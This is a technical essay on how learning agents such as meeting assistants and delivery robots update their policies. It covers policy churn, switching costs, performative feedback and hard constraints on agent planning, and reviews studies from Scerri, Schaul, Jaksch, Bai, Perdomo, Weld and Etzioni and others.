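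A further simulation suggests when to expect that sensitivity. Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision makers and found the best strategy for each. When waiting did little harm, the best strategy was usually to hand the decision to the best decision maker and wait. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually to give that person a brief chance and then let the agent decide. Between these extremes, the length of the best strategy varied much more from group to group, so other details, such as how fast people responded, had more influence on the plan.

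The test most relevant to online updating varied the user's average response time. The number of states in which the agent asked barely changed, except for one sharp fall, which came at a longer response time when the penalty for asking was smaller. Behaviour in the ask-or-act example also changes abruptly. If answers arrive at a constant rate and the assistant waits five minutes, the response probability is 0.5 when the average response time is 7.2 minutes. Revising the estimated average from 5 to 6 minutes does not change the assistant's behaviour, but revising it from 7 to 7.5 makes the assistant stop asking.

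Scerri and colleagues explain that the difference in quality between the user's decisions and the agent's often fell within a narrow range, so many of the 2,800 states reached their thresholds at about the same response time. Had the thresholds been spread out, the decline would have been gradual. As it was, a user would have seen no effect from most updates to the estimated response time, but an occasional update could have changed her agent's behaviour in many situations at once.

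### Could users still have noticed changes?

The flat parts of the curves don't rule out noticeable changes, because the tests counted actions without recording which states they belonged to. If an update made the agent stop asking in 100 states and start asking in 100 others, the total would stay the same. The count also gave every state equal weight, although an agent may encounter a few every week and most hardly ever. An update that changes the action only when the user is in her office five minutes before a meeting affects just one state in 2,800, but she may be in that state several times a week.

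The flat regions around the deployed settings also concern costs, which the builders chose, whereas learning revises probabilities. The tests don't show how close each user's response time was to the sharp fall. There is some evidence that borders were nearby, since the best two strategies had almost equal values in most of the cases that Scerri and colleagues compared. A user also answered much more slowly away from her workstation. The designers intended that this difference alone could take her across a border, but she would then find it hard to tell whether the agent was reacting to her location or to a new estimate.

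The published sensitivity tests contain only total counts, which are not enough to settle the question. Researchers would need each agent's policy before and after every update and a log of the states it encountered. They could then count how often an update changed an action the user later saw. The dates of code changes would let them separate learning from reprogramming, and records of complaints and overridden decisions would help show whether people noticed the changes in behaviour.

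### Policy churn in neural networks

The meeting assistant keeps its estimates in a table, so each answer or silence changes one estimate, and only actions that depend on that estimate can change. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. All states share the network's weights, so an update can change the action in states unrelated to the new data.

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, as they learned to play 15 Atari video games. They compared each network with a copy that was one update older and counted how often the two rated different actions as best. A single update changed the top-rated action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. The researchers had also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the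 action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured answer was about one. Over a training run of ten million updates, such an agent changes its top-rated action about a million times in each state.

Much of this change had no effect on performance. Late in training, when scores had levelled off, each update still changed the action in about 5% of states. One reason is that different policies can have the same value, as when a character can reach a goal equally well by going up and then left or by going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues describe each update as moving the network's value estimates across the borders of "greedy regions", within which the action with the highest estimated value in each state stays the same. These correspond to the policy regions of an MDP, except that value estimates determine the region instead of probabilities.

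Small differences between action values contributed to the churn. Churn fell substantially when the researchers used a learning method that widens the gap between the values of the best and next-best actions. Replacing the deep network with a linear function had an even larger effect, whereas holding the training data fixed did not greatly reduce churn. In a small game called Catch, exact value iteration with a table reached the best policy in ten steps and made an average of only 0.09 changes per state. Schaul and colleagues propose that high churn requires both a noisy learning process and a network in which each update can affect every state.

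An assistant that counts answers and plans exactly should therefore change its behaviour far less often than these agents, and its designer can trace each change to an estimate that crossed a border. Schaul and colleagues suggest that planning may also reduce churn in systems whose world model is a neural network, but they leave this for later research.

Churn was sometimes useful during training. The agent did well in many games even when it never took random actions, because its changing policy gave it enough variety of experience. When the researchers removed both the random actions and most of the churn, performance collapsed in most games. They kept most of the benefit by having a separate copy of the network choose the actions and refreshing it about every 1,000 updates, so the agent's policy had been changing much more often than exploration required.

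These measurements come from fairly small networks, of 1.7 and 5.5 million parameters, during training. A user would see changes this rapid only if the system acted on each new version of its network while she was using it. If the system trained in the background and replaced its policy once a month, she would see the combined effect of many updates at once.

*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how, in agents that use one network to estimate values and another to choose actions, changes in each network cause changes in the other. An update to the value network alters its estimates for states outside the training data, which changes the direction of the next update to the action network. That update changes actions in other states, and the new actions affect later value estimates. Some of these unintended changes look like improvements under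 the current estimates, but according to the paper, the improvement may be illusory because the estimates are themselves changing.

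## Analysis and simulation: what updating gains and what it costs to update less often

A revised estimate gains very little when it lands just across a threshold, but correcting a designer's first guess can gain a great deal if that guess was far from the truth. Doshi and Roy (2007) measured the gain from such corrections in *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, using a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands.

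The wheelchair's speech recogniser often mishears, so its dialogue manager has to decide whether to set off, check a guess or ask again. Doshi and Roy modelled these decisions as a partially observable MDP, in which the system has to infer a hidden state (here, the user's intended destination) from what it hears. The designer guessed how likely each keyword was for each destination and gave these guesses the weight of a few imaginary observations. After every successful dialogue, the manager added the new words to its counts and replanned.

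In one user test, the learning manager had a mean reward of 37.2, compared with −16.9 for a manager that kept the designer's guesses. Each handled 36 dialogues, with the same destinations in the same order. Reaching the right place earned 100 points and choosing the wrong one lost 500.

Most of the gain came from the parking lot, where the mean rose from −187.7 to 49.1. The user called it "the deck", a word the designer had not linked to any destination, so the fixed manager kept asking where to go. The average over the other four destinations rose only from 25.9 to 34.1. The learning manager did worse at the information desk, scoring −35.8 against the fixed manager's 39.0, which Doshi and Roy attribute to a single outlier. In a further test with real output from the speech recogniser, the mean rose from 45.0 to 55.9, and most of the gain again came from one destination that the user called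 by an unexpected name.

Doshi and Roy describe these tests as anecdotal, and the wheelchair never drove. Still, the tests show a plausible pattern, in which learning helped a lot where the initial model was badly wrong and much less elsewhere. In *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces* (Atrash and Pineau, 2009), scarce data limited the gain. Atrash and Pineau used 263 recorded phrases to learn a wheelchair user's preferences, which are rewards rather than probabilities. The learned models came closer to the target policy but still matched it in fewer than one step in six.

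### Learning when to act alone

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot that delivers packages on a campus. At each door or crosswalk, the robot can leave the action to a person, ask for approval, act while a person stands ready to override it, or act alone. It uses past feedback to estimate the chance of approval, refusal or override, then chooses the level of autonomy with the lowest expected cost, including the cost to the person. It must ask permission before trying a level that its current rules forbid.

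The share of actions at each level, in percent, changed as follows when the robot repeated the same delivery.

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person acts | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Robot asks first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot acts under supervision | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Robot acts alone | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

By episode 150, after about 275 pieces of feedback, the robot was choosing the lowest-cost level in almost every state it could reach. The expected cost of a delivery rose at first, then fell to a steady level. When the deliveries varied, the robot needed about 450 episodes and 375 pieces of feedback to get close to the best level across the whole campus.

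The robot eventually performed better and behaved more consistently, but its early behaviour was a poor guide to what came later. It acted alone less and less over the first 25 episodes, and an observer might have expected it to become still more cautious. By episode 100, however, it was acting alone four times out of five. These are averages from simulations with an artificial supervisor, so they don't measure how such swings would affect a person.

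Sometimes the gain comes from adding a feature to the model. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), a robot gets approval to open a closed door about half the time, apparently at random. Once it records each door's size, it finds that the person approves every light door and refuses every heavy one.

The meeting assistant could have the same problem. Suppose its user answers 80% of its questions when she is at her desk and 20% when she is elsewhere, and she is at her desk for half of her meetings. An assistant that ignores her location estimates a response probability of 0.5, which is the threshold for asking in the ask-or-act example. Asking and moving the meeting are both worth 6 points on average. If the assistant asks only when she is at her desk, the average rises to 6.6. This gain is much larger than it could get by refining the estimate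 of 0.5, and she can learn the new rule because she knows where she is.

### When a switch repays its cost

Let c be the loss that the user bears when the assistant switches policy, measured in points of reward. It covers her surprise, any missed meeting and the time she takes to learn the new behaviour. Unlike a penalty on every action that differs from the old policy, it applies once per switch. If the new policy gains g points per decision and n decisions remain, the switch is worthwhile only if

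g · n > c

When c is 5, a gain of 0.095 per decision takes 53 decisions to offset the switch, and a gain of 1.6 takes 4. At one meeting a week, the user whose response probability is 10/21 would wait a year to benefit, while the user who answers one question in ten would benefit within a month.

The gain per decision is (β − α) times the distance between p and the threshold p*, so the rule becomes

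|p − p*| > c / (n(β − α))

This creates a band around the threshold in which the assistant keeps doing what it is already doing. The band for β − α = 4, p* = 0.5 and c = 5 is as follows.

| Decisions left | Keep the current action if p is between |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.475 and 0.525 |
| 200 | 0.494 and 0.506 |

With 50 decisions left, an assistant that currently asks will keep asking after the two silences, because 10/21 is just inside the band. Tallies of 12 in 23 and 12 in 25 are also inside it, so chance variation no longer makes the assistant switch back and forth. If p is known and lies inside the band, keeping the old action loses at most c in total. The band widens as the number of remaining decisions falls, so an assistant near the end of a project should change its behaviour only for a large gain.

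The size of c depends partly on how the change happens. A designer might reduce c by announcing the change, or by training the updated system to agree with the old one where users relied on it.

### What an uncertain estimate adds

If the assistant must either switch now or never switch, only its average estimate of p matters, because the expected gain is linear in p. But it can usually wait for more data, and waiting is more valuable when the estimate is uncertain.

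Suppose the user answers either 40% or 60% of questions, and the assistant's data put the probability of the 40% case at 0.6. There are 100 decisions left, and c is 5. If the assistant stops asking now, it gains 0.4 points per decision in the 40% case and loses 0.4 in the 60% case. The expected result, after subtracting c, is

0.6 × (40 − 5) + 0.4 × (−40 − 5) = 3

The rule therefore recommends a switch. If the assistant instead asks 20 more questions first, and stops only if it gets 10 answers or fewer, it will stop 87% of the time in the 40% case and 24% of the time in the 60% case. With 80 decisions left after the test, the expected result is about 10.5 points. Waiting is much better, even though the immediate switch had a positive expected gain. It is especially valuable here because an assistant that stops asking gets no more data.

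The increase from 3 to 10.5 is the value of the extra information. Basich and colleagues use a similar calculation to define a system as having learned enough when more feedback would not, on average, improve its choice of level.

The assistant could also ask the user directly. Doshi and Roy, in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, gave their wheelchair a question about its own behaviour, such as whether it should drive to the printer now. The dialogue manager kept a sample of possible user models and calculated the expected loss of each action:

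expected loss of a = Σ wᵢ · (Vᵢ − Qᵢ(a))

Here wᵢ is the weight of model i, Vᵢ is the value of the best action in that model, and Qᵢ(a) is the value of action a. If every action's expected loss was too high, the manager asked the user what to do. Four users held 57 dialogues with it, and it never tried to drive to the wrong place. It asked such a question in 79% of dialogues in the first half and 48% in the second. The study had no comparison group, and Doshi and Roy could not separate the effect of learning from that of the system's novelty wearing off.

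For the meeting assistant, the equivalent question would be "Should I stop asking before I move your meetings?" Asking this would interrupt the user once, but her answer would be better evidence than two silences, and the question would warn her of the change.

### Algorithms that replan rarely

A system can also change less often by replanning on a fixed schedule. Researchers measure the resulting loss by regret, which is how much less total expected reward a learning system gets than it would by following the best policy from the start.

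*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a policy until the number of times it has taken some action in some state has doubled, then recomputes it. If the meeting assistant applied this rule to its count of questions, it would replan after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 questions. The two silences, at questions 20 and 21, could not affect its behaviour until it replanned after question 32.

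This delay does little harm because each new observation improves the estimate less as data accumulate. The typical error of an estimate is proportional to 1/√n, and the current policy always uses at least half of the data, so its typical error is at most √2 (about 1.4) times what it would be with all the data.

Over T steps, with S states and A actions, UCRL2 has regret of at most the order of DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. D is the expected number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. When T is at least SA, the number of policies it computes is at most

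S · A · log₂(8T / (SA))

With four states and two actions, that is 80 policies in a thousand steps and 159 in a million. UCRL2 also plans with the most favourable model consistent with its data, so it keeps trying actions whose value is uncertain. This would help an assistant that might otherwise stop asking too soon. But even when replanning is infrequent, a new policy can differ from the last in many states.

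*Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (Bai, Xie and colleagues, 2019) defines two measures of policy change. The local switching cost counts the combinations of state and step for which the action changes at each update, and sums these counts over all updates. The global switching cost counts only how many times the policy changes. Neither measure exactly matches a user's loss, because she encounters some states every week and others never.

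Their algorithm uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. It keeps two copies of these values. One changes after every observation, while the other, which chooses the actions, changes only on certain visits to a state. For a task with H steps, repeated K times, the main results are:

| Quantity | Order of growth |
|---|---|
| Regret of the simpler version, apart from logarithmic factors | √(H⁴SAT) |
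| Regret of the refined version after enough steps, apart from logarithmic factors | √(H³SAT) |
| Local switching cost of either version | H³SA · log(K/A) |

The regret is of the same order as that of the earlier algorithms that update after every repetition. Bai and colleagues also prove that for any algorithm whose local switching cost is at most HSA/2, there is an MDP in which the regret is at least KH/4, a quarter of the largest possible reward. Too few changes lead to high regret because the algorithm has to change its policy to try the available actions in each state.

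These guarantees concern the long run. For a two-step task, the schedule of Bai and colleagues updates the acting copy on each of the first 44 visits to a state and action, and then whenever the visit count grows by about 8%. At one question a week, the assistant would update without delay for most of the first year, so the acting copy would reflect the two silences immediately. The doubling rule would delay that update.

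Later work has reduced regret while keeping switches rare. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025) explain in *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning* that the UCB-Advantage algorithm achieves regret of order √(H²SAT), the best possible apart from logarithmic factors, with only a logarithmic number of switches. But its guarantee starts after a burn-in period that grows with S⁶ and H²⁸. Another algorithm shortened this period to the order of SAH¹⁰ but updated its policy after every repetition. Zhang and colleagues combine the short burn-in with a logarithmic number of switches.

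Even the shorter period is long for one user. With four states, two actions and two steps per meeting, SAH¹⁰ is 8,192 steps, or 4,096 meetings. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 79 years of weekly meetings. The bounds describe the worst case, so an assistant might learn much faster. A service could reach this many meetings by pooling data from many users, if they are similar enough to share a model.

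### When learning itself requires a switch

The algorithms above assume that probabilities stay the same. The adversarial bandit problem is harder because it drops this assumption. In each of T rounds, the system chooses one of K actions and sees only the loss from that action. An opponent who knows the algorithm has fixed all the losses in advance. Regret is now the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action over all T rounds.

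With no penalty for switching between actions, the smallest achievable worst-case regret for K actions over T rounds is of order √(KT). Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres (2014) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that a penalty of one unit per switch raises it to order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, the regret for two actions and a million rounds rises from about 1,400 to 12,600.

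A simple strategy reaches this order by keeping the same action throughout each block of B rounds. It then switches at most T/B times, but the regret from slower learning grows to about √(KTB). The number of switches and this regret are equal when B is (T/K)^(1/3), about 79 rounds in this example.

The difficulty is that the losses of all the actions can drift up and down together. If the system observes one action in March and another in June, most of the difference may come from the drift. It gets the clearest comparison just before and just after a switch, so it has to pay for switches in order to learn. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, gives greater weight to these observations. The preprint claims regret of order

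K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / log^(2/3)(2 + T/K)

when T is large compared with K, along with a proof that no algorithm can improve on this order. Simple blocks are therefore not quite optimal. In the example above, the new denominator is about 5.6, but the formula omits constants that could be larger than this improvement.

If the system sees the losses of all the actions, not just the one it took, switching costs add almost nothing to its regret. According to *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026), the best achievable regret is then of order √(T log K) with or without switching costs. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) works out the regret for cases in between, where taking one action also reveals the losses of some others. A meeting assistant may get some of this missing information from the user's answers to questions about lunch. If those answers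 predict whether the user will answer questions about meetings, the assistant can keep its estimate up to date without changing how it handles meetings.

### When habits drift

UCRL2 and the Q-learning algorithms assume that the user's response probability is fixed. They update less often as data accumulate, which is sensible when new data only confirm the old estimate but harmful when the probability changes.

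Suppose a user answers 80% of the first 64 questions and 20% of those after that. An assistant that replans each time its question count doubles will replan at question 128. By then the average over all its data is 0.5, so asking still appears as good as moving the meeting. If it keeps asking until it replans at question 256, it loses 1.2 points per decision after the change, or about 230 points in total. An assistant that uses only the last 20 questions would detect the change after about 11 questions, but its estimate would always be noisier.

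Jaksch, Ortner and Auer also analyse a version of UCRL2 that restarts from time to time. If the MDP changes at most ℓ times, the algorithm's regret grows with ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) instead of √T. The designer must know ℓ in advance to set the restart schedule. Each restart also discards useful data if the MDP has not changed.

The adversarial results allow losses to change in any way, but they compare the system with the best single action. If the user answers 80% of questions in the first half of the year and 20% in the second, always asking and always moving the meeting both average 6 points. An assistant that switches at midyear averages 6.6. A system could therefore have no regret by the adversarial definition and still miss the entire gain from adapting.

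Drift also changes the break-even rule. If the user's habits have a 1 in 50 chance of changing at each decision, the current estimate will be useful for only about 50 more decisions, even if she keeps the assistant for years. The designer should therefore use 50 for n, which widens the band. Rapid drift makes fresh data more valuable, but it also leaves fewer decisions over which the benefits of a switch can outweigh its drawbacks.

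### When the user adapts to the assistant

The assistant may change the user's habits. Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor gives feedback with fixed probabilities, but acknowledge that people's responses may change as they watch the system perform. They expect the responses to settle if the system's abilities stay the same. If the system keeps updating its policy, each update can change how people respond, which can lead to another update.

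For example, a user who expects the assistant to cope without her may answer fewer questions. Suppose her meetings vary in importance, so that an assistant that estimates she will answer with probability θ asks about a share θ of them. Suppose also that, once she is used to this, she answers with probability 0.2 + 0.6θ. If the assistant starts with an estimate of 0.8 and collects plenty of data before each update, its estimates will be 0.80, 0.68, 0.61, 0.56 and so on, approaching 0.5. Each new estimate accurately measures how she responded to the previous policy, but the share of meetings the assistant asks about falls from 80% towards 50% because she has come to rely on it.

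Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) study this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < m / L

The sensitivity ε limits how much the distribution of the data can change for each unit of change in the model. Training minimises a loss function whose curvature is at least m and whose slope changes by at most L for each unit of change in the model or the data. When the model is a single probability and the loss is half the squared error, m and L are both 1, and the condition becomes ε < 1. The example satisfies this with ε = 0.6, so each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable point by at least 40%.

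If the user reacts in the opposite direction, the estimates oscillate. She might answer less when the assistant asks more, because she is tired of interruptions. With a response probability of 1.1 − 1.2θ, the stable point is 0.5, but an estimate that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.38, then 0.64, then 0.33. The condition fails because ε is 1.2, and each update moves the estimate further from the stable point. Early arrivals among the Electric Elves users could have started a similar cycle.

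At a stable point, retraining on more data leaves the model unchanged, so the user can learn what the system does. But the model may perform worse than one that takes her reaction into account. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two models are close when the sensitivity is low, under further conditions on the loss function.

With a sharp threshold, there may be more than one stable policy. Suppose every meeting has the same threshold of 0.5, and the assistant continues to learn from questions about lunch. The user answers 60% of questions if the assistant asks about meetings and 40% if it doesn't. Both policies are stable, because 60% is above the threshold, so the assistant keeps asking, and 40% is below it, so the assistant keeps acting alone. Asking is worth 6.4 points and acting alone is worth 6. A run of silences could move the assistant to the worse policy, and it would then stay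 there even though its estimates were accurate.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) extend the theory to MDPs in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy, and a policy is stable if it is optimal in the MDP that it produces. Ordinary planning can switch to a very different policy after a tiny change in the rewards or transition probabilities, so repeated replanning may never settle. To make the solution change smoothly, they add a penalty, with strength λ, on the squared frequencies with which the system takes each action in each state. Retraining converges if λ is large enough compared with the sensitivity of the rewards and transition probabilities to the policy.

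For the single ask-or-act decision, subtracting λ/2 times the squared frequencies gives a policy that asks with probability

π = ½ + (4p − 2) / (2λ)

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With λ at 4, lowering the estimate from 10/19 to 10/21 reduces the probability of asking from 51% to 49%, so the sudden switch disappears. But for a user who answers 80% of questions, the assistant asks only 65% of the time and loses 0.42 points per decision.

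The penalty also removes the choice between two stable policies. If the user's response probability rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.6 as the assistant asks more often, retraining converges to a policy of asking about half of the meetings. She then answers half of the questions, and the policy is worth 6 points, the same as never asking. Updates no longer change the assistant's behaviour, but before any particular meeting she has only an even chance of correctly guessing whether it will ask.

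## Proofs and tests: fixed constraints that no update may break

A penalty on change discourages a system from violating the user's expectations, but a large enough gain in reward will still outweigh it. Some expectations should hold regardless of the reward. For example, a user who collects her son from nursery at noon wants no meetings then, whatever her assistant has learned about how fast she answers messages. An inviolable constraint protects her by ruling out a state or an action before the planner compares any rewards.

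*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) proposes giving an agent a set of conditions it must never cause, even to carry out a direct order. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

Their main constraint, dont-disturb(C), takes a condition C, such as "this file either still exists or has a copy on tape". A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every file,

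C true in W₀ ⇒ C true in Wⱼ, for every j from 1 to n

where W₀ is the situation at the start and Wⱼ the situation after action j. A weaker constraint, restore(C), only needs C to be true again when the plan ends, as when an agent recompresses the files it had to open. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's orders, and her orders take priority over a restore constraint.

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each effect against each constraint. If deleting a paper would break the file rule, the planner can first copy the paper to tape. It can also keep the action if the condition was already false at the start, or if it can prevent something the harmful effect depends on. Otherwise it looks for another way to free the space, and refuses the order if it finds none.

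The definition compares each situation with the initial one, so an agent doesn't have to repair what somebody else has already broken. It also means that dont-disturb constraints never contradict one another, since doing nothing satisfies them all. But Weld and Etzioni made three assumptions that a meeting assistant can't rely on: the agent has complete and correct information about the initial situation, nobody else changes anything, and every action has one predictable result.

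### Four constraints for a Markov decision process

*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) proposes constraints for agents that plan with a Markov decision process (MDP). Scerri and colleagues describe the four types of constraint in full, with an algorithm and proofs.

| Constraint | What the policy must satisfy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 | No meeting moved to 12:00 |
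| Forbidden action | The probability of ever reaching the state and taking the action there is 0 | Nothing except asking, if the user is in her office at meeting time |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 | The meeting gets a definite time |
| Required action | The probability of eventually reaching the state and taking the action there is 1 | Colleagues get a message about the delay |

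Users of the Electric Elves actually forbade their agents to reschedule meetings into lunchtime. Scerri and colleagues suggest the office rule for a user who knows she will always make the decision herself when she is in her office. The two examples of requirements are invented.

Users entered constraints through a form by choosing values for features such as the meeting time or their own location. Each choice applied to every state with that value, so a user could restrict hundreds of the 2,800 states at once without having seen them. Users could also combine features. For example, one constraint stopped an agent from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if teammates had already received information about the user's attendance.

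### How the planner applies them

Scerri and colleagues modify value iteration so that each state gets a triple ⟨F, N, U⟩ instead of a single value. F is true if the agent might break a forbidding constraint from that state onwards. N is the set of requirements that the agent is certain to satisfy, and U is the expected reward.

At the start, the planner looks only at each state itself. It sets F to true for the forbidden states, puts into N any required-state constraint that the state meets, and sets U to the state's own reward. Each sweep then looks one step further ahead. For an action a in state s,

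F(s, a) = true if s is a forbidden state, or a is a forbidden action in s, or F(s′) is true for any possible next state s′

N(s, a) = requirements met by s or a, plus those in N(s′) for every possible next state s′

U(s, a) = expected reward, calculated as in ordinary value iteration

The planner ranks any action with F false above any action with F true, whatever their rewards. If two actions have the same value of F, it ranks the one that satisfies more requirements higher, and it compares rewards only if they are still tied. An action worth 1,000 points with a slight chance of a noon meeting therefore ranks below an action worth 1 point with no such chance.

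A constraint can affect decisions far from the state that the user had in mind. Suppose she forbids the assistant to schedule meetings at 12:00 or to start a meeting without her. She is late for a meeting at 11:30, and the assistant can delay it to 11:45 or move it to 2 p.m. If she is still missing at 11:45, it can ask her what to do, delay again to 12:00, or start without her. If it asks and she doesn't answer, its only options are to delay to 12:00 or start without her.

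| Situation | F at the start | F after sweep 1 | F after sweep 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting moved to 12:00 | true | true | true |
| 11:45, question unanswered | false | true | true |
| 11:45, user still missing | false | false | true |
| 11:30, user missing | false | false | false |

In the first sweep, both actions that remain if the user doesn't answer a question break a constraint. The second sweep rules out asking her at 11:45, because she might not answer. The third rules out the delay to 11:45, so the assistant moves the meeting to 2 p.m. Neither constraint mentions 11:30 or 2 p.m., and the user may be baffled that a few minutes' lateness has postponed her meeting by two and a half hours.

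The extra work grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Because reward has the lowest priority, the planner can also compute F and N first, discard the actions that fail, and then run ordinary value iteration on the rest.

### What the theorems prove

The theorem about forbidding constraints states that an agent following the computed policy from state s has zero probability of breaking such a constraint if and only if F is false in s. The proof sorts states by the fewest steps in which a violation could occur. The planner finds violations zero steps away, then one step away, and so on until it has covered every state from which a violation is possible. If a state has no path to a violation, F is never true in any of its next states, so F stays false in that state too.

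The theorem about requirements states that the agent will satisfy every requirement with probability one if and only if N contains them all. Scerri and colleagues only sketch the proof, and loops complicate it. Suppose the user requires the assistant to get an answer from her, and it repeats its question until she replies. If she answers each question with probability 0.5, the chance that she hasn't replied after ten questions is less than one in a thousand. This chance shrinks towards zero with each further question, so she will eventually answer with probability one.

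The algorithm never counts this requirement as satisfied, because a silence always leads back to the same state. Scerri and colleagues chose to treat such cases as failures. In effect, the agent must satisfy the requirement within a fixed number of steps, which is stricter than the definition in the table. This suits a meeting assistant, because an answer with no deadline may arrive after the meeting.

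Constraints can also conflict. Suppose a user forbids noon meetings and requires a 30-minute delay whenever she is late. If she is late for an 11:30 meeting, the planner can't satisfy both constraints. It obeys the prohibition and breaks the requirement, though a designer can reverse this priority. The triple shows that a requirement is missing from N, so the agent can tell the user about the conflict.

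The algorithm is less useful when every available action might break a prohibition. F records only that a violation is possible, so an action with a 0.1% chance of a noon meeting ranks equally with one that has a 90% chance. The algorithm then chooses between them based on requirements and reward. Unless the reward function also penalises noon meetings, the agent may take the much riskier action.

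### What an update can change

The size of a probability affects U but not F or N, which depend only on the support, the set of next states that the model gives a probability above zero. An update that leaves every support unchanged preserves the forbidding guarantee, although the planner may choose a different permitted action.

Suppose a delay to 11:45 sometimes becomes a delay to 12:00 because the group already in the room overruns. The assistant can learn how often this happens from afternoon meetings, where the lunch rule doesn't apply. It estimates the risk at 0.02 after one overrun in 50 delays, and at 0.005 after one in 200. Even at the lower estimate, 12:00 is a possible next state, so the planner still rules out the delay.

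Suppose the record contains 40 delays and no overruns. The raw frequency of overruns is 0/40, so 12:00 drops out of the support and the planner permits the delay. But if the true risk is 0.02, the chance of seeing no overruns in 40 delays is 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%. The theorem still holds for the model but no longer protects the user in the office.

Adding one imaginary observation of each outcome keeps the estimated probability of an overrun above zero. After 40 delays without an overrun, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(40 + 2), or 1/42, and the planner still rules out the delay. It would do so even after 4,000 delays without an overrun, when the estimate would be 1/4,002.

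The details of the formula matter. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe an estimator with a prior weight w for each of k possible next states:

estimate = (w + count − 1) / (total count + kw − k)

With two possible next states and no overruns in 40 delays, the formula estimates the probability of an overrun as 1/42 if the prior weight is 2, but as zero if the weight is 1. This is because it returns the most probable value, which for a weight of 1 (a uniform prior) is the raw frequency. The average value under that uniform prior is 1/42. Two programmers could therefore both start from a uniform prior and write assistants that disagree on whether to keep the lunch rule.

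The designer must also decide which transitions smoothing should treat as possible. If the designer added an imaginary observation for each of the 2,800 states, every action could lead to every forbidden state, so F would be true everywhere and could not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and learns only their probabilities. If the designer's list includes every transition that can really happen, any constraint that the planner satisfies in the model also holds in reality. Listing extra transitions makes the agent more cautious than necessary, and omitting a real one can invalidate the guarantee.

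A mistaken estimate of zero is also hard to discover safely. Suppose the true risk of an overrun is 0.02, but the assistant has seen none and starts to delay one late-morning meeting a week. On average, it will take 50 weeks to produce a noon meeting, which breaks a constraint the user thought was absolute. The estimate then rises above zero and the assistant stops using the delay, so the user sees its behaviour change a second time.

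Constraints can even make a policy switch more abrupt. In the 11:30 example, an assistant whose user has answered 20 questions out of 20 has a raw estimate of 1, so its model gives an unanswered question zero probability. Under that model, it can safely delay to 11:45 because it can always ask her then. After one silence, the estimate falls to 20/21, and the delay breaks her constraints because she might not answer. If the short delay was worth 8 points and moving the meeting to 2 p.m. is worth 5, the value of the best permitted plan drops by 3. Without constraints, the optimal value would change smoothly with the estimate instead of jumping.

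An update can also add a possibility while the agent is already acting. If the assistant learns at 11:45 that questions can go unanswered, F becomes true in its current state. No new plan can then restore the guarantee, and the most it can do is warn her.

### What the states leave out

Correct probabilities don't help if the states describe the situation wrongly. Suppose the assistant stores meeting times in Los Angeles time while its user is visiting New York. A meeting recorded at 9:00 takes place at noon for her, so her constraint doesn't apply. A rule for when she is in her office depends on sensors, and if they wrongly place her elsewhere, the assistant may act alone when she has forbidden it.

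The theorem doesn't cover colleagues moving a meeting to noon if the model leaves out that possibility. If the model includes it in every state, no state is safe and the planner has no acceptable policy. Weld and Etzioni's definition avoids this problem by restricting only the effects of the agent's own actions. In an MDP, the user can get a similar result by forbidding the action of moving a meeting to noon instead of the state in which a meeting is at noon.

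In *Asimovian Multiagents*, Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues (2007) apply Asimov's first two laws, on preventing harm and obeying orders, to teams of people and agents with incomplete information. They argue that agents must detect and overcome uncertainty while still following the laws. For the meeting assistant, this could mean checking the user's time zone before moving anything. The check interrupts the user, and it helps only if the designer anticipated that the user might travel.

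### Ten constraints from the Electric Elves users

Scerri and colleagues tested how far real constraints restrict a planner. They merged the constraints from all the users, which gave ten distinct ones, and added them one at a time to an MDP for a single meeting. They repeated this with five different orders and with three larger versions of the model.

| Measure | No constraints | All ten constraints |
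|---|---|---|
| States in the original model | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Mean permitted actions per remaining state | 3.289 | 2.476 |

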